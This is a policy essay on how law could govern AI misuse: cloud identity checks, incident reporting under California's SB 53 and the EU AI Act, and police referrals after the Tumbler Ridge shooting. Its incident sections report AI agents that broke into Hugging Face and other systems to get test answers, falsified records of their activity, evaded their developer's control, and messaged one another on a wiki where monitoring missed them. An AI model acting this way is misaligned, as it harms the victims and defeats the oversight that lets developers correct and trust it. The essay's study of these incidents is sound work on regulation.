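Banks must verify who their customers are, and governments have considered the same rule for cloud providers. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can supply. Someone who wanted to train a dangerous model in secret would probably have to rent from one of them. Under such a rule, investigators could start from records of who rented the chips, and providers could turn away customers who refused to identify themselves.

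The United States has come close to requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. A 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to impose this requirement, mainly because of cyberattacks. A second order, in 2023, called for providers to also report foreigners who train large AI models that could help with such attacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. The department had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks, stayed in place.

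California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that included checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train the largest models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The state's later law on advanced AI, SB 53, omitted these checks. Even without a general rule, providers have their own reasons to identify customers, such as getting paid and complying with sanctions.

Checks on large customers are easier to justify than checks on everyone because they turn away fewer honest customers. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers misuse AI. Checking everyone would turn away 50 of the offenders, along with the 1% of honest customers who lack the right documents. That is about 10,000 honest customers, or 200 for each offender turned away. Checking only the 2,000 customers who rent the most computing power would turn away about 20 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but honest customers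 will outnumber offenders in any realistic case.

However, a threshold high enough to spare small customers would miss most of the misuse described here. A modifier can make a model of a classmate on a home computer, and the firm with the letter-writing app needs only a few rented machines. Criminals can also rent through a reseller or, as Microsoft's case suggests, use an honest customer's account. Customer checks would therefore do little about deepfakes or fraud, and are mainly a precaution against rare and severe dangers, such as a hostile group training its own model for cyberattacks.

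For ordinary misuse, a cloud provider's duties should start with keeping records. The provider could log each complaint it receives from the police, victims or developers about AI misuse, along with the type of service involved and how it responded. It could also record whether a customer it had cut off came back under another name. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could all do this without reading anything their customers store.

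## Which AI incidents must be reported to regulators, and by whom?

A regulator can make little use of a cloud provider's or developer's records if it doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Incident-reporting laws therefore require companies to tell the authorities about certain events soon after discovering them. The newest of these laws apply only to developers of the most advanced models and only to events that fit a legal definition. Several incidents in 2026 tested those definitions.

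### Who knew what about the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) was the first public account of that month's intrusion. An autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's internal systems and reached some datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and had told law enforcement, but it did not know which model had carried out the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated, according to the German broadcaster DW.

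Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, that the agents ran on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. A regulator investigating the intrusion would find that the victim and the developer hold different evidence, as it would if a criminal had misused the models to carry out the attack.

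Hugging Face could see what the attacker did inside its systems. OpenAI knew which models were running, what it had asked them to do and which safeguards were off. It could also connect the attack with events elsewhere. On 28 July it disclosed that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The owners of those accounts may not have noticed the intrusions.

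Safeguards against misuse also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it had to use an open-weight model instead. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access, but a smaller victim might not have had the staff or computers to run its own model.

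The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, pointed out that outsiders still depended on OpenAI for most of the facts. Even Delangue had to ask OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI voluntarily brought in METR and another research group to assess the models' behaviour.

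### California's "critical safety incident"

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

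| Category of critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | No, the damage was far smaller |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No, nobody was hurt |
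| A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

An incident falls under the deception category only if it meets all of several conditions, one of which is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena thought the models might simply have used every available means of solving the task. Later details make deception easier to argue. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, note that some of the agents had falsified transcripts of their own activity.

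The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The intrusion probably meets this condition, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the intrusion meets it, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured. But OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both among the ways a catastrophe could happen. A developer could honestly decide either way, and one that preferred not to report would have a respectable legal argument.

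The definition also suits misuse by people poorly. If someone made a chemical weapon with a model's expert help, the developer would have to report it under the catastrophe category only if the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did over a billion dollars of damage. The category covers cyberattacks and theft only when a model carries them out without meaningful human supervision. It would therefore exclude a fraud against pensioners in which a gang directed each step, however much money the gang stole.

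Even when an incident must be reported, the required report contains little information. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, provide a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It may add to the report later but doesn't have to.

### The developer has to know the answer first

Arnold and Llerena object to the category on deception mainly because it is circular. A government wants incident reports to find out whether a model has become more dangerous, but under this category a developer has to report an incident only if it already demonstrates greater danger. The developer often can't know this without an investigation, and the government can't ask for an investigation into an incident it hasn't heard about.

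The deadline adds to the problem because the 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. A developer still deciding whether the incident demonstrated more risk could argue that the 15 days had not begun. It would then gain time by investigating slowly, and might never have to report if it never finished the investigation.

Each developer also sees only its own incidents. Suppose ten developers each have one agent escape from a test, and each estimates a 10% chance that its case is a sign of materially greater risk. None would conclude that its incident demonstrates such a risk, so none reports it. But if the cases are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is such a sign (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A regulator with all ten reports could compare them and look for a common cause.

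SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries might mention an escape that doesn't count as a critical safety incident. But developers choose which assessments to make, so they can reduce what they have to send by assessing less.

A high threshold is useful because a state office with few AI specialists could not study every strange thing that models do. But a high threshold need not depend on a judgement about future catastrophe. "The model entered another company's computers" also sets a high threshold, and a developer can check it against its logs on the day it learns of the incident.

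### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act has two reporting rules. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 55 to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Both use the term "serious incident", but the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) explicitly excludes Article 55.

Under Article 73, the provider normally has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to tell the national authority. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that fail to report risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Commission gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027. Article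 73 should therefore have little practical effect before then.

Article 55 already applies. It requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, "without undue delay". The difficulty is that lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, before they added rules on models, and never adapted it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

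- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had nothing to report, because its agents took data and credentials without damaging any equipment. SB 53 explicitly counts intangible property, but only towards its billion-dollar threshold.

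The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Its examples include cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The code of practice for general-purpose models also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches that their model's involvement led to. OpenAI has signed the code, which gives companies five days to report such breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

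Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, but Bastians and Herbosch find the Commission's reading compelling because reporting is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks, and the code counts a model's ability to attack computers as one of those risks. A developer that disagreed would run a considerable risk, because the Commission has been able to fine it since August 2026. But a company that had not signed the code could fairly object that the Act doesn't mention cyberattacks as serious incidents.

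### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on the market, so Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Küsters reads Article 55 as covering only models already on the market. Aviation has no such gap, because its independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

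Bastians and Herbosch disagree, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, during the incident but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. An incident counts even if the model caused it indirectly, and a report about Sol would be useless if it left out the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack. The argument works for this case, but if the research model had acted alone, Küsters would have had the stronger position.

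MLex (2026) points to another possible answer, that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. The agents did reach real systems, but the Act's rules on real-world testing are written for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test away from real systems. The Commission could settle the matter by stating that the exemption ends once a model affects anyone outside the developer. Under that rule, companies could still test dangerous abilities privately.

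OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office despite these doubts. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations. In October the office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

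### Incidents that stayed hidden for months

Other incidents took much longer to reach the public or the authorities.

| Incident in 2026 | How it became known | Did OpenAI report it to the EU's AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May | Independent researchers published an account in September | No formal report by 18 September |
| Agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring | Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Yes, according to the Commission |
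| An agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June | The Australian government learned of it in September | OpenAI has not said |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face disclosed it within days, and OpenAI identified its models five days later | Yes |

RubyGems distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Bastians and Herbosch describe OpenAI's agents flooding it with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI, however, said the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company said it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The AI Office already knew about the case and was in touch with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had received no formal report.

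The AI Act probably didn't require a report if OpenAI's account is right, but the guidelines on cybersecurity breaches might well have if the researchers are right. A regulator that hears only from the company can't find out which account is correct. In this case, the regulator didn't hear from the company first.

The agents on the German wiki wrote about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report about the incident, although Euractiv wrote later that month that there was none. Regnier's confirmation seems the better evidence because he is a named official, but neither the Commission nor OpenAI has published the report or its date. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki met the Act's definition of a serious incident,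 since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. A company may still choose to report such a case because, under the code of practice, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The delay in the Medicare case is the most troubling, because the victim was a government. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the AI Office. Even a timely report to the AI Office or California would not necessarily have helped, because neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the developer to tell the organisation its model broke into. A separate duty to warn the victim would take little effort to meet, and the victim can often limit the damage fastest by changing its passwords.

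All these laws also depend on someone noticing the incident. The Next Web points out that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the wiki. If a reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, a developer that misses the incident is under no pressure to report it.

### LawAI's proposed triggers

A California executive order has directed a state agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control, including cases like the one involving Hugging Face. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions* contains the most detailed proposal. LawAI, a research institute, also published Arnold and Llerena's article, so the two works don't independently support each other.

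LawAI would replace the current categories with events that a developer can observe. Each of the following would be reportable whether or not it caused any harm:

- someone gains access to, changes or copies out the weights of an unreleased model without permission
- a model gets round its developer's controls
- a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

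A developer would also have to report deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to in certain high-risk areas. These include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and autonomous cyberattacks and other crimes.

Under these rules, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, and nobody would have had to decide whether it involved deception or an increased risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach would be reportable if the agent acted autonomously. The RubyGems incident would be reportable on the researchers' account but perhaps not on OpenAI's, and an observable trigger doesn't resolve disagreements about what happened. The wiki incident would be reportable only if the agents had to get around a control to post there.

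For less clear cases, LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and any other incident they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. The code of practice already requires developers to take near misses into account when they review their risks, as Hennis notes, but not to report them. LawAI's catch-all category is broad but hard to enforce, because a developer can say it didn't consider an incident important. The category would mostly protect companies that want to report and need a clear legal basis for doing so.

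SB 53 currently covers only incidents involving a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and public information doesn't confirm whether OpenAI's research model exceeded that threshold. LawAI's amendment would also require a frontier developer to report incidents with any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would close a gap, because training methods improve and smaller models may soon be as capable as today's largest. But the definition of a frontier developer would still depend on computing power, so a company that had never trained a model above the threshold wouldn't have to report incidents, even if it built a very capable smaller model. Neither would one that fine-tuned someone else's model.

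Finally, LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. This is probably the most important amendment, given that outsiders discovered the agents on the wiki. Companies will disagree about what is reasonable, so the requirement would work best if the regulator specified some minimum checks, such as reviewing every connection from a test environment to the open internet. LawAI also recommends giving the state powers to investigate incidents and share reports.

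The proposal covers misuse less well. A model that attacks a hospital on its own would trigger a report, but a model that gives a criminal step-by-step help with the same attack might not, unless the attack damaged critical infrastructure. Lawmakers could add an observable trigger for misuse too, such as a developer finding that a customer used its model in an attack that reached a real target. The report could describe the method and the safeguard that failed without naming the customer, since whether to identify a user to the police is a separate decision.

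### Volume, cost, secrecy and tests

Broad reporting triggers could swamp a regulator with reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and many such attempts might count as getting round a developer's controls. If a developer ran a million test sessions a month and a model evaded a restriction in one of every thousand, that company alone would file 1,000 reports a month, most of them about trivial cases. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had a similar experience with Amazon's million reports.

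If one in a thousand of those evasions reached a system outside the company, there would be only one urgent case a month. Regulators could sensibly require a prompt report of that case and a periodic count of the rest, with a few examples. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reporting for many events. A count of minor evasions seems worth requiring because a sudden rise could be an early warning, although Gailmard, Spence and colleagues would leave minor events to voluntary reports.

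Reporting an incident need not take a large developer much work. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if reporting quickly would interfere with stopping an attack, the developer could send a simple notice first and a full account afterwards. The investigation behind the full account takes more work, but a responsible company would investigate an escape anyway.

A stronger objection is that a detailed report about an escape may reveal trade secrets or an unfixed security flaw, information that criminals would value highly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and provides only for an annual anonymised summary, starting in 2027. That protects companies well, but other developers with the same weakness might not learn about it in time. LawAI's proposal would let the state send them confidential alerts. A regulator that stores detailed accounts of unfixed flaws also becomes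 a target, so the first notice should describe what happened and leave the method for later.

The objection about discouraging tests matters most for safety. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of dangerous abilities, the kind of test that regulators want developers to run. If testing leads to embarrassing reports, some companies will test less. Arnold and Llerena would set a minimum for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by assessing less. They would also let companies submit anonymised or combined reports.

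Bastians and Herbosch discuss a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, which shields people from sanctions when they report incidents. The AI Office could at least promise to treat companies as acting in good faith if they report all their incidents. The protection should cover the act of reporting, but not every mistake that led to the incident. A developer that secured a test environment badly should still be held responsible after reporting the incident, particularly if it waited three months to warn the victim.

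Industry's objections to SB 53 were partly about who should make the rules. OpenAI and business groups opposed the bill and argued for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but supported the bill because it did not want to wait for them. In September 2026 there was still no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). OpenAI has since called for common global standards on incident reporting.

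### What deployers and hosts could add

The duties in SB 53 and Article 55 fall on developers. Deployers and hosts mostly fall under older laws that aren't specific to AI. Merken and Scarcella list the main American ones. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is important to investors. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches that expose certain personal information, and healthcare and finance have additional federal rules. EU data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator.

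Whether these laws require a report depends on what the victim lost, not on what attacked it. Hugging Face, for example, might have had to report that personal data was stolen, but not that an AI agent stole it. The laws also rarely cover misuse that involves no break-in. If the firm with the letter-writing app discovers that a customer has defrauded 500 pensioners, it may not have to report the fraud, because there was no data breach and the fraud may not matter to investors.

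| Actor | What it must report | What it may be the only one to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Data breaches; from December 2027, serious incidents with most high-risk systems in the EU | What its product allowed the user or agent to do, and which customers complained of harm |
| Model hosting platform | Data breaches; in the US, CSAM it becomes aware of | Which accounts and files an attacker used, and what happened inside the platform |
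| Cloud provider | Data breaches; in the US, CSAM it becomes aware of | Whether machines rented by several customers took part in the same attack |

In the EU, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system will have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. This duty won't cover fraud committed with the letter-writing app, because the app isn't high-risk.

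Deployers also need information from their suppliers, because they can't discover a supplier's incident for themselves. In May 2026 an attacker inserted malicious code into TanStack, a widely used software library, and OpenAI later disclosed that the attack had affected two of its employees' devices. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma uses the case to ask what evidence a deployer should preserve after an incident at a supplier. A deployer could record which version of the supplier's model it was using and when the supplier warned it.

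California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on 16 July. But the state asks on its form why the incident qualifies, and Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible, let alone whether it had deceived its developer. The state must review developers' reports but may ignore anyone else's.

A better form for hosts and deployers would ask only for what they can see. A host could report when an AI agent entered its systems, what the agent did, and that the model is unknown. The regulator could then ask the few developers with sufficiently capable models to check their logs for the same hours. The duty to report should cover only serious attacks, since a small hosting platform may see thousands of failed attempts a day. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have logs to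 check, and the host's report might be the only record the regulator receives.

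## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

Unlike most reports to an AI regulator, a report to the police has to name the customer so that officers can find them, even though that person may have done nothing wrong. In 2025, OpenAI's staff debated reporting a ChatGPT user in Canada to the police and decided against it, eight months before she killed eight people.

### Tumbler Ridge

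In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the user's account for conversations about gun violence. Employees then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen people took part, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a Minnesota law journal. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) that the company's leaders decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for a police referral. OpenAI closed the account and did not contact the police.

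She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI and the police each had access to only part of the evidence. OpenAI had the conversations, but it couldn't check whether anyone in her home owned a gun or whether her family, school or doctors were worried about her. The police could check gun licences and earlier calls to an address, and could visit her, but they didn't have the conversations. In December, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, was still investigating the shooting. Whether a referral would have helped depends partly on how much officers already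 knew about her. A report from OpenAI might have persuaded them to act if they already had concerns, but otherwise it would have been a foreign company's warning about someone they had never heard of.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025, OpenAI had looked for "credible and imminent planning" and found none. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might be dangerous without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria.

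This is easy to say now that the person has killed eight people. A better test of the new criteria is how many other accounts from 2025 the company would also have reported to the police under them.

The date of the change also matters because, if OpenAI was using the new criteria before February, it could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. In March the AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Companies should do this routinely whenever they lower a threshold, since they have already found and read the relevant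 conversations.

### The lawsuits

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits in California. Staff and students from the school announced 30 more in early September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had brought on the new suits by leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

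OpenAI first tried to move the cases to British Columbia. It argued that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California and that British Columbia's law might leave some families with very little compensation.

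On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits, by then 41. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes its two main arguments. The first is that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. That might help OpenAI defend what ChatGPT wrote, but it seems a poor answer to the complaint that OpenAI failed to call the police. The second is that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone. The plaintiffs allege that two reviewers considered the user a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

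In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denies having a duty to warn. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI staff had read the conversations and discussed a referral.

Accounts of ChatGPT's behaviour differ. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The magazine *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. Both accounts could be true, since she exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT.

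On 3 December the judge ordered that most of the conversations be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The parts about making weapons stay sealed for now. The judge has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn.

### Three existing duties to report

US law requires online services that actually know of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The largest services face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report, but the law does not require them to search for the material. The company has to recognise an illegal picture, which is much easier than predicting what a person will do. Even so, Amazon sent a million reports with no usable information under this system.

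Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the Tumbler Ridge case. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The rule covers hosting services of any size, although Van Dort describes it as a rule for large platforms. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the credible and imminent planning OpenAI looked for. If the user had been in France, reviewers who thought she might well attack somebody would arguably have had to report her. But it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, because it stores what users type but also writes its own replies.

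The third rule comes from the California case *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

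| Rule | What triggers the duty | Whom to tell | Duty to search for cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on CSAM | Actual knowledge of the material | NCMEC | No |
| Article 18, EU | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | No |
| *Tarasoff*, California | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable person | The victim, the police or both, depending on the case | No |

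Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a therapist's because some users, including the shooter, treated ChatGPT as a therapist. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That objection is rather formal. A more important difference is that a therapist knows each patient and is trained to assess them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom want help with a recipe or a spreadsheet.

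Stacey also has to show an identifiable victim. O'Leary's explanation of the new criteria suggests that the conversations OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 did not set out a target, means and timing. Even a threat against a school might not identify anyone in particular. A law modeled on *Tarasoff* would therefore probably exclude many mass shootings. *Tarasoff* is also a warning against relying on referrals alone, because the therapist did call the police.

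All three rules require some reports, while other laws only allow them. Van Dort explains that the US Stored Communications Act generally stops communication services from giving users' messages to the government, but makes an exception if the service believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law also permits disclosure in an emergency. But the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that the US law applied to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, chatbot companies are freer to report users than many people assume, and users have less protection against being reported without good reason.

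### Should the law set a threshold?

Eby wants federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The Logic reports that he called OpenAI's promised changes "cold comfort" to the people affected by the shooting. A company can reverse a voluntary change at any time, and a competitor may choose a different threshold for contacting the police.

Van Dort proposes a law modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material. Companies would send conversations that their software flagged as serious threats to a central tipline, whose experts would decide which ones to pass to the police. The same experts would judge cases from every company, and a company's fear of bad publicity would not affect the decision. However, the experts could receive very many false alarms.

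In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a duty to report private conversations. Geist argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that a low threshold would send the police after innocent people. The reasoning for such a duty would also apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. Geist would instead make companies publish their standards for contacting the police and yearly totals of what they disclose. Geist would judge OpenAI by whether it followed a sound process.

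Eby and Geist both see a role for the government in setting the threshold for reporting, since Geist accepts that the government should develop uniform standards if companies' published ones turn out to be too strict. They disagree on whether the government should start now, before anyone can compare companies' standards, and on whether companies should have a legal duty to report.

A narrow duty would meet some of Geist's objections. The law could require a referral only when a company's own reviewers have concluded that a user poses a credible threat of killing or seriously injuring somebody. Companies would not have to read more conversations than they do now. But a company could avoid the duty by employing fewer reviewers or by telling them not to record such conclusions, so the law would also need to set a minimum standard of review.

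### Ten attackers among 100 million users

False alarms are a problem even with a very accurate detector, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 of whom plan an attack in a given year, and software flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. These numbers and those below are invented.

The software catches 9 of the 10 attackers. It also flags 0.01% of the other 99,999,990 users, or about 10,000 people. They might include novelists, teenagers making bad jokes, and people who are angry but would never hurt anyone. If the company reported everyone the software flagged, only about one report in 1,100 would concern an attacker. For half the reports to concern attackers, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one user in 11 million.

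The company could have people review each case first. Suppose the reviewers report 80% of the attackers they see and 2% of the other users. The police would then receive reports on about 7 attackers and 200 other people. Or the law could require a report only if the user has named a target and stated a plan. Suppose 40% of the flagged attackers have done both, compared with 0.1% of the other flagged users.

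| What the company reports | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| Those who still seem dangerous after human review | 7.2 | 200 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| Those who named a target and stated a plan | 3.6 | 10 | 26% | 6.4 |

Human review removes 98% of the false alarms while losing fewer than two attackers. A large company could afford it, since 10,000 cases at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time employees. Requiring a target and a plan before reporting spares nearly everyone else who is falsely flagged, but misses almost two thirds of the attackers. Going by O'Leary's account, this requirement would probably have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter too.

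Whether 200 mistaken reports are too many depends on what the police do with them. Van Dort notes that an unexpected visit can frighten somebody in a mental-health crisis and end in violence. But the police could first check their own records. Suppose half the attackers have a worrying record, such as an earlier threat, compared with 1% of the other people reported. Of the 207 people, the police would then find such records for about 4 attackers and 2 others. They would have much better reason to visit those six than OpenAI's report or the police record alone would give them.

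This is the best argument for letting companies refer people who have not named a target, but such referrals would also send the police about 200 innocent people's private conversations. A tipline like Van Dort's could reduce this intrusion if it received only reviewed cases, checked them against police records and deleted those where it found nothing further, though it would still miss attackers with no record.

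The calculation also assumes that users behave the same way under any rule. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some attackers will stop mentioning their plans, and the software will catch fewer than 90%. Many more people who have violent or suicidal thoughts but no intention of hurting anyone may stop talking about those thoughts, including some who would have taken the chatbot's advice to see a doctor.

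A correct report may not prevent an attack. If the police stopped one in three of the attackers reported after human review, the rule would prevent between two and three attacks, not seven. To estimate the real figure, governments would have to record what happened after each referral.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its best-known provision would keep children under 16 off social media, but it also covers chatbots. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says the bill's rules on crisis intervention are almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

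Those rules apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a person is available at that moment, but it does not have to tell the police.

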